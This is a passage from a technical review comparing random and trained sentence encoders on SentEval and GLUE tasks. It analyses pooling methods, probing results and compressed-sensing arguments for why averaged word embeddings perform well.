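| RandLSTM | 76.9 | 89.2 | 81.7 | 82.8 |
| TreeLSTM | 75.6 | 90.3 | 80.7 | 81.9 |
| BOREP | 75.3 | 88.5 | 82.1 | 81.8 |
| Convolution, window of 3 | 74.9 | 88.7 | 79.1 | 79.8 |
| ESN with fixed settings | 70.4 | 88.9 | 78.4 | 79.2 |
| Convolution, window of 4 | 74.3 | 85.2 | 78.0 | 78.5 |
| Self-attention | 68.0 | 84.9 | 73.7 | 77.7 |

The averages span five points, and the more elaborate architectures do no better overall. BOREP, which ignores word order, is within about a point of the random LSTM and level with the TreeLSTM. BOREP amounts to a convolution with a window of one word, and as the window grows, the average in the table falls from 81.8 to 79.8 to 78.5. A wider window gives the probe access to word combinations, but a random network combines words without regard to which combinations matter.

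Self-attention scored lowest. In a self-attention layer, each word's new vector is a weighted sum of vectors from the whole sentence, and the weights depend on how well the words match under learned projections. With random projections the matches are arbitrary, and Enguehard and colleagues see no reason why this mixture should beat BOREP. Adding positional encodings made little difference. They conclude that an encoder must be trained before it can use the information its architecture makes available, and that the only exception is the TreeLSTM's result on question types.

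Training makes the architectures much more alike. In the 2018 study, the downstream averages of the three networks were as follows.

| Training | LSTM, last state | LSTM, max pooling | Gated ConvNet, max pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 73.2 | 79.9 | 65.1 |
| Autoencoder | 72.6 | 74.2 | 72.6 |
| French | 80.5 | 80.8 | 77.6 |
| Entailment | 82.4 | 83.8 | 80.1 |

The best and worst architectures were almost 15 points apart before training and less than four points apart after entailment training. Entailment training raised the score by 3.9 points for the max-pooled LSTM, 9.3 for the last-state LSTM and 15.0 for the ConvNet, yet the trained ConvNet was still the weakest of the three. A large gap between trained and random encoders can therefore mean that the random version of an architecture is unusually poor. The gap can even change sign between architectures, as autoencoder training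 lowered the max-pooled LSTM's score by nearly six points but raised the ConvNet's by more than seven.

### InferSent and SkipThought against three random encoders

Wieting and Kiela wanted to know how high the scores could go without training the encoder, and how much the two best-known trained encoders, InferSent and SkipThought, improved on that. Because the published InferSent had pooled over padding, they trained their own version, InferSent-3, on SNLI and MultiNLI with GloVe embeddings. For SkipThought, they used the version with layer normalization. The random encoders' scores are means over five seeds.

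| Encoder | Length | MR | CR | SST2 | MPQA | SUBJ | TREC | SICK-E | MRPC | SICK-R | STSB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOE | 300 | 77.3 | 78.6 | 80.0 | 87.6 | 91.3 | 81.5 | 78.7 | 72.9 | 80.2 | 70.5 | 79.9 |
| BOREP | 4,096 | 77.4 | 79.5 | 81.8 | 88.3 | 91.9 | 88.8 | 82.7 | 73.9 | 85.5 | 68.5 | 81.8 |
| RandLSTM | 4,096 | 77.2 | 78.7 | 81.5 | 87.9 | 91.9 | 86.5 | 81.8 | 74.1 | 85.5 | 72.4 | 81.8 |
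| ESN | 4,096 | 78.1 | 80.0 | 83.0 | 88.5 | 92.6 | 87.9 | 83.1 | 73.4 | 86.1 | 74.4 | 82.7 |
| InferSent-3 | 4,096 | 79.7 | 83.4 | 83.5 | 88.9 | 92.6 | 90.8 | 84.1 | 76.4 | 88.5 | 77.3 | 84.5 |
| SkipThought | 4,800 | 79.4 | 83.1 | 82.9 | 89.3 | 93.7 | 88.4 | 79.5 | 73.2 | 85.8 | 68.9 | 82.4 |

Wieting and Kiela compared the best random encoder on each task with the trained ones. On average, the best random encoders scored 1.7 points below InferSent-3 and 0.4 points above SkipThought. InferSent-3 tied with the ESN on telling subjective from objective sentences, and led by half a point or less on MPQA and SST2. Its largest leads were 3.4 points on product reviews and 2.9 on STSB.

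The paper contains two small errors. Wieting and Kiela write that the ESN beats BOREP and RandLSTM on all tasks, but in their table it does so on only eight. BOREP has a small lead on TREC (88.8% to 87.9%), and RandLSTM has one on MRPC (74.1% to 73.4%). TREC has 500 test questions, so BOREP's lead there amounts to four or five questions, and the ESN's score had a standard deviation of 1.0 across seeds. Wieting and Kiela also list SkipThought as 0.5 points ahead of the best random encoder on TREC. That is its lead over the ESN, but BOREP scored 0.4 points higher than SkipThought. After this correction, the best random encoder leads SkipThought on six tasks instead of five, and its average lead grows from 0.36 to 0.45 points.

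The figure of 1.7 points for InferSent needs some care. It is the distance to the best of three random encoders, and one of those, the ESN, had 256 combinations of settings to choose from. The matched random encoder for InferSent is RandLSTM, which also used max pooling here because that had won on the validation data. The gap between the two is 2.8 points on average:

| Task | STSB | CR | TREC | SICK-R | MR | SICK-E | MRPC | SST2 | MPQA | SUBJ |
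|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent-3 minus RandLSTM | 4.9 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Training helped on every task. On most tasks, the gap is several times RandLSTM's standard deviation, which was 0.5 points or less on every task except TREC. The table includes only one training run of InferSent-3, so it doesn't show how much the scores would vary across training seeds.

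The three studies found fairly similar gaps for entailment training. For a max-pooled bidirectional LSTM, the average gap was 3.1 points in 2017, 3.9 in 2018 and 2.8 in 2019, even though the networks differed in size and the sets of tasks differed slightly. In all three studies, the gap was among the largest on product reviews and among the smallest on MPQA's short phrases.

The studies agree less about whether a random encoder is better than using the word embeddings alone. Wieting and Kiela (2019) found that all three of their random encoders beat BOE, by 1.9 to 2.8 points on average, whereas the untrained LSTM in the 2018 study scored a point lower than the mean of the embeddings. The much longer vectors in the 2019 study are a more likely reason for the improvement than recurrence, because BOREP has no recurrence and had the same average score as RandLSTM.

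### What the SkipThought comparison leaves out

SkipThought's average obscures a difference between task types. It beat the best random encoder by about one point on the six single-sentence tasks but trailed it by 2.6 points on the four sentence-pair tasks, mostly because of SICK-E and STSB. On SICK-E, even BOREP, which uses just one random matrix, beat it by 3.2 points.

SkipThought's month of training may still have helped. Wieting and Kiela expect that SkipThought would have done much better with newer word embeddings, and it also lacked the pooling that the random encoders had. The 2018 tables offer a fairer test because they compare an LSTM with fastText embeddings, trained to predict the next sentence, with an otherwise identical untrained LSTM. Training raised the average from 79.9 to 81.6 with max pooling and from 73.2 to 80.3 with the last state.

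Next-sentence prediction therefore improves the encoder, by an amount that depends on the pooling. The released SkipThought model scored below the best random encoder because the random encoder had better inputs and better pooling. This was still a poor result for SkipThought in practice, since a user in 2019 who needed features for a similarity classifier could have got better ones from a random encoder with almost no effort.

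### Where the trained encoders keep a clear lead

Wieting and Kiela also ran the ten probing tasks. They used the random-encoder settings that had done best on validation data for the downstream classification tasks, without tuning them for the probing tasks.

| Encoder | WC | Tense | SubjNum | ObjNum | SentLen | TreeDepth | TopConst | BShift | CoordInv | SOMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
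| BOE | 87.5 | 83.7 | 78.0 | 76.6 | 60.5 | 32.0 | 62.7 | 50.0 | 53.8 | 50.5 |
| BOREP | 97.1 | 86.3 | 81.5 | 79.3 | 64.4 | 33.0 | 71.3 | 49.8 | 54.1 | 49.5 |
| RandLSTM | 94.1 | 86.6 | 84.0 | 79.5 | 72.8 | 35.6 | 76.2 | 55.2 | 63.1 | 49.7 |
| ESN | 92.4 | 86.6 | 82.3 | 79.7 | 78.8 | 36.9 | 76.2 | 62.9 | 60.3 | 49.7 |
| InferSent-3 | 93.5 | 86.8 | 84.8 | 80.5 | 80.6 | 37.1 | 78.2 | 57.3 | 65.8 | 53.0 |
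| SkipThought | 79.9 | 90.2 | 86.2 | 83.4 | 79.9 | 39.5 | 82.1 | 69.4 | 68.9 | 54.5 |

RandLSTM scores within one point of InferSent-3 at predicting the tense of the main verb and the number of its subject and object. SkipThought beats the best random encoder by two to four points on these three tasks, though it had the advantage of training on the corpus that the test sentences come from. BOREP is also close behind, so word order can't matter much here. Verbs in the same sentence tend to share a tense, for instance, so a probe can often get the answer from any of them. BOREP had the best score on word content, 97.1%, 17 points more than SkipThought.

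Trained encoders score higher on tasks that depend on word order. BOREP cannot detect two swapped neighbouring words, and its score of 49.8% is about chance. The random recurrent networks capture some of the order, with RandLSTM scoring 55.2% and the ESN 62.9%, but the trained SkipThought encoder reached 69.4%. For swapped clauses, BOREP scored 54.1%, RandLSTM 63.1% and SkipThought 68.9%. For top-level phrases, the best random encoders scored 76.2% and SkipThought 82.1%.

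Training on entailment did not give InferSent the same advantage. It detected swapped neighbours less often than the ESN did, and only 2.1 points more often than its own untrained architecture. Training on SNLI may not teach a model to detect such errors, since swapping two neighbouring words would change the label of few pairs. SkipThought's decoders had to produce sentences word by word in the right order, which is a more plausible way to learn normal word order.

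Wieting and Kiela's RandLSTM did much worse on some probing tasks than the untrained max-pooled LSTM of 2018, scoring 55.2% against 70.6% on swapped neighbours, 35.6% against 46.2% on tree depth and 49.7% against 73.3% on SOMO. The choice of probe does not explain the gap, because the 2018 scores were almost as high with logistic regression. The odd finding that entailment training lowers every probing score did not recur in 2019, when InferSent-3 beat RandLSTM on nine of the ten tasks, all except word content. The 2018 probing scores of the untrained max-pooled LSTM are therefore an unsafe basis for an argument, although its downstream scores are in line with those of the other studies.

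### Replications with more training tasks and more languages

In the largest follow-up with recurrent encoders, *Can You Tell Me How to Get Past Sesame Street?* (2018), Wang, Hula and colleagues trained a two-layer bidirectional LSTM on sixteen single tasks and three combinations of tasks. They froze each encoder and tested it on GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks that partly overlaps with SentEval. They used a random LSTM as the baseline.

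| Training of the encoder | GLUE average | CoLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2 | 16.9 |
| Replies on the forum Reddit | 66.9 | 15.3 |
| Translation into German | 68.1 | 16.7 |
| SkipThought | 68.7 | 16.0 |
| Entailment (MultiNLI) | 69.1 | 16.7 |
| Language modelling, 30 million sentences | 70.4 | 30.7 |
| All tasks together | 70.4 | 33.2 |

Of the sixteen encoders trained on a single task, seven had a higher average score than the random encoder, seven had a lower one and two had the same. Running the random baseline with five seeds gave a standard deviation of 0.4 points, so most of these differences could be noise. Only the encoder trained on language modelling, which is predicting words from their context, was clearly better.

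Most of that advantage comes from CoLA, the task of judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. Language modelling raised the CoLA score by almost 14 points, which accounts for about 70% of the difference in the nine-task average. Entailment training did not improve the CoLA score, just as it did little to improve InferSent's score on swapped neighbours. The replication thus matches the earlier pattern, with small gaps on most practical tasks and a large one where the answer depends on word order and form.

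Wang and colleagues' design favours the random baseline. A skip connection passes the word representations past the encoder to the task model, so the words remain available even if the encoder scrambles them. The task model, used instead of logistic regression on pooled vectors, is also more powerful than SentEval's probe. It learns a projection of the encoder's outputs before max pooling, then applies a network with a hidden layer, and on four of the sentence-pair tasks it lets the words of the two sentences interact. The word representations come from a pretrained part of ELMo, a language model that also supplies context-dependent word vectors.

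In a second experiment, the LSTM received the full ELMo vectors as input. With these vectors, a random LSTM averaged 70.5, slightly more than the best trained encoder without them, and scored 38.5 on CoLA. The CoLA score reflects what ELMo had already learned about word order, since the skip connection carried its vectors to the task model intact. A random encoder's score is therefore only meaningful alongside a description of its inputs.

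The results so far are all for English. *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages* (Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych, 2020) tested seven encoders in English, Turkish, Russian and Georgian. Three involved no training beyond the word embeddings: the mean of the embeddings, a concatenation of their mean, minimum and maximum, and a random LSTM. The other four included InferSent, trained separately for each language on machine-translated entailment pairs. The probes were logistic regressions with roughly 10,000 examples per task, a tenth of SentEval's usual number.

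The correlations between each encoder's probing-task scores in English and its scores in another language were mostly zero or weakly positive. The mean of the embeddings was the only encoder with a positive correlation between English and more than one of the other languages, so a random LSTM's strengths and weaknesses in English are a poor guide to its strengths in other languages. Ranking the seven encoders on each probing task gave a similar result. The English ranking correlated positively with the rankings in all three other languages only on the swapped-neighbours task.

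These correlations rest on only five to seven tasks in one analysis and seven encoders in the other. Eger and colleagues also set a correlation to zero when its p-value was above 0.2, so a zero may only mean that the data were too sparse to show a relationship. An earlier comparison of English and Polish by Krasnowska-Kieraś and Wróblewska found mostly matching results. But Turkish and Russian mark much more of their grammar on the words themselves than English does, and their word order is freer. Both differences could change how much an encoder gains from learning about word order, so a developer working in such a language would have to measure the gap there instead of using the English figure.

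## What pooling keeps from the word vectors

The mean of the word embeddings, with no encoder, averaged 79.9 on the ten downstream tasks, less than five points below InferSent. A linear probe on that mean only gives each word a score and averages the scores, which is enough for most of these tasks.

### One score per word

A linear probe takes the dot product of the sentence vector with a weight vector v and adds a constant b. If the sentence vector is the mean of n word embeddings, the output is

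v · (e₁ + … + eₙ)/n + b = (v·e₁ + … + v·eₙ)/n + b

Each word therefore has a fixed score, v·e, wherever it occurs, and the probe averages the scores. This makes the probe a bag-of-words classifier that can't set each word's score independently. An ordinary one learns a separate weight for every word in its vocabulary, which may mean 20,000 weights or more. Here the 300 numbers in v determine all the scores. Two words a and b differ in score by v·(e_a − e_b), so words with similar embeddings get similar scores.

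The restriction helps when training data are scarce. In this example, v is (2, −1) and the constant is 0:

| Word | Embedding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| good | (2, 1) | 3 |
| superb | (2, 0) | 4 |
| bad | (−1, 1) | −3 |
| not | (0, 1) | −1 |
| plot | (1, 2) | 0 |

"Superb" gets a high score even if it never appeared in the training sentences, because its embedding is close to that of "good". "Superb plot" averages 2 and "bad plot" −1.5, so the probe labels both correctly.

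It gets "not good" (1) and "not bad" (−2) wrong, and no other choice of v and b would fix all the errors. If "good" scores higher than "bad", then "not good" must score higher than "not bad", because "not" adds the same amount to both. A probe with a hidden layer could label all four correctly, since their mean vectors differ.

Averaging also discards word order, which is a harder limit to overcome. "Good, not bad" and "bad, not good" have the same mean, (1/3, 1), and the same score, −1/3. The probe classifies both as negative and gets the first one wrong. A more powerful probe would not help, because its input is identical for the two phrases.

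Shen, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Baseline Needs More Love*, measured how much such cases matter. They trained an LSTM classifier on texts whose words had been shuffled, then tested it on texts in their normal order. Accuracy hardly changed on Yahoo question topics (72.8% to 72.9%) or SNLI entailment (78.0% to 77.7%). On Yelp reviews it fell from 95.1% to 93.5%, about the same as their mean-pooled model, which ignores word order. However, these reviews are much longer than SentEval's sentences, and Shen and colleagues suspect that order matters more in short texts, which contain fewer informative words.

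On sentence-pair tasks, the probe also receives the element-wise product of the two sentence vectors. With mean pooling, that product is the average of e ∗ f over all pairs of a word e from the first sentence and a word f from the second. The probe can therefore score each pair of words, for instance giving a high score to words that are the same or similar. This helps a lot on relatedness and paraphrase tasks, where sentences with the same meaning often share words.

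### Recovering the words from a sum

The probe can also use the pooled vector to check whether a particular word occurred. Suppose all embeddings have length 1 and any two are nearly orthogonal, so their dot product is close to 0. Let z be the sum of a sentence's embeddings and e the embedding of "good". Then z·e is close to 1 if "good" occurs once in the sentence and close to 0 if it doesn't occur. A linear probe can compute this by using e as its weight vector.

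The accuracy of the check depends on the number of dimensions d. For random embeddings whose entries are +1/√d or −1/√d, the dot product of two different words has a standard deviation of 1/√d. In a sentence of 20 words, the total error has a standard deviation of about √(20/d), which is 0.26 with 300 dimensions and 0.11 with 1,600. With a cut-off of 0.5, the 300-dimensional check wrongly marks about 2.6% of absent words as present. That is tolerable when checking a single word, but with a vocabulary of 20,000 it means about 500 false positives per sentence. With 1,600 dimensions there would be almost none.

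A weighted sum of such checks gives a single weight vector v that assigns each word roughly the score the builder wants. When the embeddings are nearly orthogonal, a linear probe on their sum can therefore imitate any bag-of-words classifier, apart from some noise.

Arora, Khodak and colleagues (2018), in *A Compressed Sensing View of Unsupervised Text Embeddings, Bag-of-n-Grams, and LSTMs*, turned this idea into a theorem. Compressed sensing is the theory of recovering a long vector with few nonzero entries from a small number of weighted sums of those entries. A sentence's word counts form such a vector, with one entry per vocabulary word and nearly all entries zero. If A is the matrix whose columns are the word embeddings and x is the count vector, the sum of the embeddings is Ax. For single words, the theorem assumes the following:

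- No document has more than T words.
- The word embeddings are random, with independent entries of +1/√d or −1/√d.
- The dimension d is at least of the order of (T/ε²) log(V/γ), up to smaller logarithmic factors, where V is the vocabulary size, ε the permitted distortion and γ the permitted probability of an unlucky draw.
- The m labelled training documents are independent draws from one distribution, and the classifier is logistic regression with a suitable L2 penalty.

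Let w₀ be the best linear classifier on the full word counts. With probability at least (1 − γ)(1 − 2δ), the classifier trained on the sums has an expected logistic loss that exceeds the loss of w₀ by at most a constant times

‖w₀‖ √(ε + (1/m) log(1/δ))

The proof uses the fact that the trained classifier is a weighted combination of the training examples, which means its predictions depend only on dot products between documents. If d is large enough, multiplying by A changes these dot products only slightly, so a classifier trained on the compressed vectors can do about as well as one trained on the counts.

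The required dimension grows in proportion to document length but only with the logarithm of vocabulary size, so short sentences need fewer dimensions. The bound is still loose, because its constant is unspecified and the proof first divides the word counts by T, which means the weights in w₀ must be T times as large to make the same predictions.

The full theorem also covers combinations of up to n neighbouring words, ignoring their order within each combination, provided that no combination repeats a word. Its encoder is an LSTM whose weights Arora and colleagues chose by hand so that, for single words, it computes a running sum, so the guarantee does not cover RandLSTM.

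An argument that relies on nearly orthogonal word vectors doesn't cover GloVe or fastText, because these pretrained embeddings give similar words similar vectors. Arora and colleagues tested whether the words can still be recovered from a sum of pretrained embeddings. They summed the embeddings of each document in two film-review collections, SST (single sentences) and IMDB (whole reviews). Then they searched for the word counts that reproduced each sum exactly and had the smallest total of absolute values. Embeddings trained on Amazon reviews needed only about half as many dimensions as random ones for near-perfect recovery.

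Pretrained embeddings lost this advantage on random collections of words, where they did worse than random embeddings at 200 dimensions. Arora and colleagues suggest that words from the same document are easy to separate from the rest of the vocabulary because training has placed their vectors close together, but they leave a rigorous explanation open. Recovering the words does not by itself guarantee good classification.

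The classification results help separate the effect of the pretrained embeddings from the effect of summing. On IMDB, sums of random embeddings approached the accuracy of the full word counts as the dimension grew, as the theorem predicts. Sums of pretrained embeddings reached that accuracy with far fewer dimensions and then exceeded it. In the main comparison, sums of 1,600-dimensional GloVe embeddings were more accurate than the word counts on seven of eight tasks (for example, 79.6% against 77.1% on MR and 81.0% against 77.0% on CR) and less accurate only on TREC (85.2% against 86.8%). Summing can preserve the information a bag-of-words classifier needs, but the improvement over that classifier must come from the information about similar words in the pretrained embeddings. Arora and colleagues had trained these embeddings on product reviews, which probably helped on the sentiment tasks.

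### Length and grammar in an average

Averaged word vectors keep some information about sentence length, even though averaging divides the sum by the number of words. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) trained a probe with one hidden layer to sort Wikipedia sentences into eight length classes. Its accuracy on averaged embeddings was 45% to 65%, depending on the dimension, compared with 20% for always choosing the most common class.

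The cue to sentence length is the norm (geometric length) of the averaged vector. It shrinks as sentences get longer, because numbers scattered around zero cancel more completely when there are more of them. For n orthogonal vectors of length 1, the mean has a norm of exactly 1/√n, which is 0.5 for four words and 0.2 for twenty-five. When Adi and colleagues replaced every word with a random one, accuracy dropped only slightly, so the probe did not depend much on words typical of long or short sentences. A linear probe cannot compute a norm, but it could use a token that occurs about once per sentence, such as a full stop, whose vector has weight 1/n in the mean.

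The averaged vector did little to help a probe tell word order. Given that vector and the embeddings of two words from the sentence, the probe identified the earlier word with 70% accuracy. When Adi and colleagues removed the sentence vector and supplied only the two words, accuracy fell by about three points, because some words tend to come before others in English. On sentences with randomly permuted words, accuracy dropped to chance.

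The grammatical probing tasks have a different shortcut, which is to predict the most common tense or number in the sentence. Tense asks for the tense of the main verb, and a mean doesn't show which verb that is. But if past-tense verbs have positive scores and present-tense verbs negative ones, the average score gives the majority tense, which is usually the right answer. Conneau and colleagues found that the main verb's tense is also the most common tense in 95.2% of the Tense test sentences. The subject's number matches the most common number in 75.9% of the SubjNum sentences, and the object's number does so in 78.7% of the ObjNum sentences.

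The target words in the test sentences were not targets in training, so memorizing individual words isn't enough. Conneau and colleagues also ran a naive Bayes classifier that learns from weighted word frequencies instead of embeddings.

| Input | Tense | SubjNum | ObjNum | TopConst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 77.7 | 68.9 | 64.0 | 41.9 |
| Mean of fastText embeddings | 89.1 | 82.1 | 79.8 | 68.1 |

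Some of the difference may come from the more flexible classifier used with the embeddings. Still, shared word scores should produce this pattern, since fastText places an unfamiliar past-tense verb near familiar ones. On SubjNum, the mean scores above 75.9%, so the probe must use more than the majority number. It probably also uses verb forms such as "was" and "were". For TopConst, Conneau and colleagues suggest that embeddings reveal parts of speech. One class of questions must contain a word such as "how" or "what" and often has an auxiliary verb, and an average can reflect both.

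### Why knowing the words goes so far

Conneau and colleagues also correlated probing scores with downstream scores across more than 40 sets of sentence embeddings. Word content, which tests how well a sentence's words can be identified from its embedding, was the only probing task with a significant positive correlation with every downstream task, including sentiment, entailment, paraphrase and similarity. Probing scores for sentence length correlated negatively with scores on most downstream tasks.

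Conneau and colleagues concluded that the downstream tasks do not require particularly abstract knowledge, at least from the encoders of that time. The correlation alone is weaker evidence than it would be with 40 independent encoders, because many of them shared an architecture or a training task. Word content is also not sufficient for a top score, since BOREP identified words better than InferSent but had a lower downstream average. TREC was the exception among the downstream tasks because it correlated with more of the probing tasks than any other.

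### What max pooling keeps

With max pooling, repeating a word doesn't change the sentence vector, and a word that doesn't have the largest value in any dimension has no effect on it. With the toy embeddings above, the maximum for "good, not bad" is (2, 1), the same as the embedding of "good". The same probe now gives both "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" a score of 3, so this time it gets the second phrase wrong.

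With max pooling, a word affects the probe's output only through the dimensions where it has the largest value in the sentence. Its contribution therefore depends on the other words, and the output is no longer an average of fixed word scores. The maxima also tend to rise with sentence length. For example, the largest of five draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.16, and the largest of twenty averages 1.87. A linear probe can detect this increase by adding up the dimensions.

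Max pooling over twenty 300-dimensional word vectors keeps an average of only 15 values per word. BOREP with 4,096 rows raises this to about 205. Each row of its random matrix defines a direction, and max pooling records how far the sentence's word vectors extend in that direction. With enough directions, these maxima determine the convex hull of the word vectors, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. Twenty different embeddings in 300 dimensions will normally all be corners of that shape, so each is the largest in some direction. The wide random projection can therefore preserve words that direct max pooling would lose. With mean pooling, it adds nothing for a linear probe. Wieting and Kiela justify the larger size with Cover's theorem, by which a nonlinear mapping into more dimensions makes classes easier to separate linearly.

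Shen and colleagues found some support for the common explanation that max pooling picks out the important words, but only in embeddings they had trained together with a max-pooling classifier. Most values in those embeddings were close to zero, and the words with the largest values in a dimension often shared a topic. One dimension had "nonmetal", "pka", "chemistry" and "quarks" near the top, although the data had no label for chemistry. GloVe embeddings have far fewer values near zero. With frozen GloVe vectors, the largest value in a dimension may well come from an unimportant word.

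### How random recurrence leaves traces of order

A random recurrent network puts traces of word order into the vectors before pooling, without training. In the echo state network without an activation function, a word with embedding e that is k places from the end contributes RᵏVe to the last state, where V is the random input matrix and R the random recurrent matrix. The word "good" therefore contributes one vector as the last word, another as the second-to-last word, and so on. If these vectors are nearly orthogonal, a linear probe can check for a word in a particular position just as it can check for a word in a sum. Conneau and colleagues similarly describe the random recurrent matrix of their untrained LSTM as providing "a form of positional encoding".

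*Short Term Memory Capacity in Networks via the Restricted Isometry Property*, by Charles, Yap and Rozell, also uses compressed sensing. It proves guarantees for recovering past inputs from randomly connected linear networks when those inputs are approximately sparse in some basis. A sentence is sparse when its words are one-hot encoded, so the theory makes the mechanism plausible, although an LSTM, with its gates, is not a linear network.

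Mean pooling then removes much of the order again. Adding up all the states of the linear network gives the word in position j a total contribution of

(I + R + R² + … + Rⁿ⁻ʲ)Veⱼ

where I is the identity matrix. If the spectral radius is below 1, this series soon stops changing as it gets longer, so all words except the last few are multiplied by nearly the same matrix. Suppose neighbouring words a and b, in positions j and j + 1, change places. The mean changes by Rⁿ⁻ʲV(e_a − e_b)/n, up to sign. The more words follow the swap, the less of it remains in the mean. A second network that reads backwards is sensitive near the start of the sentence instead, which leaves a weak spot in the middle.

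With max pooling, a state just after the swap can still supply the largest value in some dimensions, even if later states no longer carry information about the swap. This may be why the untrained LSTM from 2018 detected swapped adjacent words well above chance with max pooling but not with its last state. RandLSTM did much worse a year later, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Conneau and colleagues suspected that random recurrence preserves more than position, because their untrained LSTM also did well on SOMO, the task of detecting a replaced word. The replacement can occur anywhere in the sentence, so knowing positions should not help. But on the sentences that human judges had also rated, the network labelled 83% as altered when only 52% were, so at least 31% of its answers were wrong. RandLSTM later scored no better than chance on SOMO, which is another reason to doubt that an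 untrained network can do this task.

### Pooling with no encoder at all

Several studies tested how much information pooling alone preserves. Adi and colleagues made the cleanest comparison across sizes, training averaged embeddings and LSTM autoencoders on the same million Wikipedia sentences at 100, 300, 500, 750 and 1,000 dimensions. At 100 and 300 dimensions, the averages were far better for predicting whether a given word was in the sentence. The autoencoders were better for predicting sentence length, with 82% to 87% accuracy given enough dimensions, and word order, where the largest reached 91%.

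Above 300 dimensions, the probe recovered word content less accurately from the averaged word vectors. Compressed sensing would predict the opposite for random embeddings. A million sentences may be too little text to train good embeddings of that size, or the probe may have worked less well on longer vectors.

Shen and colleagues compared mean pooling, max pooling and the two joined. They also tried hierarchical pooling, which averages the embeddings in each window of neighbouring words and then takes the maximum over all windows. The table's first three columns cover sentence tasks, and the last three cover tasks with longer texts or sentence pairs. Shen and colleagues took most of the figures in the last row from earlier papers.

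| Pooling | Numbers per text | MR | SST2 | TREC | Yahoo | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 300 | 77.6 | 83.9 | 92.2 | 73.1 | 93.6 | 82.3 |
| Max | 300 | 76.9 | 83.6 | 89.0 | 72.7 | 93.3 | 83.8 |
| Mean and max | 600 | 78.2 | 84.3 | 91.8 | 73.5 | 93.8 | 83.3 |
| Hierarchical | 300 | – | – | – | 73.5 | 95.8 | – |
| Convolutional network | varies | 81.5 | 88.1 | 93.6 | 70.9 | 95.1 | 82.1 |

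Joining the mean and max doubled the dimensions but gained at most 0.6 points over the mean on the three sentence tasks and lost 0.4 on TREC. Hierarchical pooling gained 2.2 points on Yelp with no extra dimensions. It ignores word order within a window but keeps information about which words were close together, which helps with phrases such as "not great".

These scores are too high for a frozen-vector baseline because Shen and colleagues adapted the GloVe embeddings to each task, either by updating them directly or by training a layer on top. BOE has no such training. Their classifier also had a hidden layer, but this mattered little, since a linear classifier lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points on Yahoo and 0.1 on Yelp. Wieting and Kiela criticize Shen and colleagues for tuning this set-up extensively without giving their LSTM baselines the same preprocessing and range of settings.

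Rücklé, Eger and colleagues (2018), in *Concatenated Power Mean Word Embeddings as Universal Cross-Lingual Sentence Representations*, kept the word embeddings frozen and trained logistic regression on the pooled vectors. They generalized the average to the power mean

((x₁ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p)

which is the ordinary mean for p = 1 and approaches the maximum as p goes to infinity and the minimum as p goes to minus infinity. Their vectors join the mean, minimum and maximum. In the toy example, the minimum brings back the −1 of "bad", which the maximum had lost. They also joined four kinds of word embeddings. One was a set that they had adjusted themselves with lists of synonyms and antonyms, and another came already adjusted with word-formation rules. The averages below cover six SentEval tasks, two tasks on the parts of an argument and one on book reviews.

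| Sentence vector | Dimensions | MR | CR | TREC | Average of nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, mean | 300 | 77.1 | 78.3 | 83.4 | 77.2 |
| GloVe, mean, min and max | 900 | 76.9 | 78.6 | 85.6 | 77.9 |
| Four embeddings, mean | 1,200 | 78.2 | 79.8 | 87.6 | 79.1 |
| Four embeddings, mean, min and max | 3,600 | 78.4 | 80.4 | 90.6 | 80.1 |
| The same, standardized | 3,600 | 78.9 | 80.8 | 91.0 | 81.1 |
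| InferSent | 4,096 | 81.2 | 86.7 | 88.2 | 81.7 |

The full combination came within 0.6 points of InferSent, with slightly shorter vectors. InferSent scored almost six points higher on product reviews but lower on TREC. The last full point came from standardizing each dimension to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Standardizing adds no information about the sentence, so it must help by making the logistic regression easier to fit.

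Most of the rest came from the additional embeddings. Rücklé and colleagues found that the means of three different embeddings beat the mean, minimum and maximum of GloVe alone, with 900 dimensions in each case. The means of all four embeddings, with 1,200 dimensions, even beat the three kinds of pooling applied to two embeddings, with 1,800. At these sizes, adding embeddings trained in a different way helped more than pooling the same ones in more ways.

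## How much the classifier and the number of dimensions contribute

A linear probe on 4,096 dimensions has almost fourteen times as many weights as a probe on 300, so it can fit labels that the smaller one can't. The extra weights might raise a random encoder's score regardless of what the encoder does with the words. A counting theorem gives the size of this advantage on the training data, but simple algebra shows that some random encoders don't get it.

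### How many labellings a linear probe can fit

Suppose N sentences have vectors of d numbers each, and someone labels every sentence positive or negative. There are 2ᴺ possible labellings. A linear probe can reproduce a labelling exactly if a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, a hyperplane in more) separates the positive sentences from the negative ones. For boundaries through the origin, the number of labellings it can reproduce is

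C(N, d) = 2 × [binom(N−1, 0) + binom(N−1, 1) + … + binom(N−1, d−1)]

where binom(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The formula requires the vectors to be in general position, which means that no d of them are linearly dependent. Several mathematicians had proved it before Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gave a new proof and worked out what it meant for classifiers.

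The proof adds one point at a time. Each labelling of the first N points that a boundary can reproduce yields two new labellings if such a boundary can pass through the new point, because a slight tilt can put the point on either side. Otherwise it yields one. Requiring the boundary to pass through the new point removes one dimension, so C(N, d−1) of the old labellings yield two new ones, and C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1).

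For N = 6 and d = 3, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 5 + 10) = 32 of the 64 labellings. You can check this by hand, because if the third coordinate is always 1, a plane through the origin in three dimensions splits the points the same way as a line anywhere in two. If the six points are the corners of a regular hexagon, a line can cut off any run of neighbouring corners, and there are six runs of each length from one to five. The line can also leave all six corners on either side, which brings the total to 32. Labels that alternate around the hexagon are among the other 32, which no line can produce.

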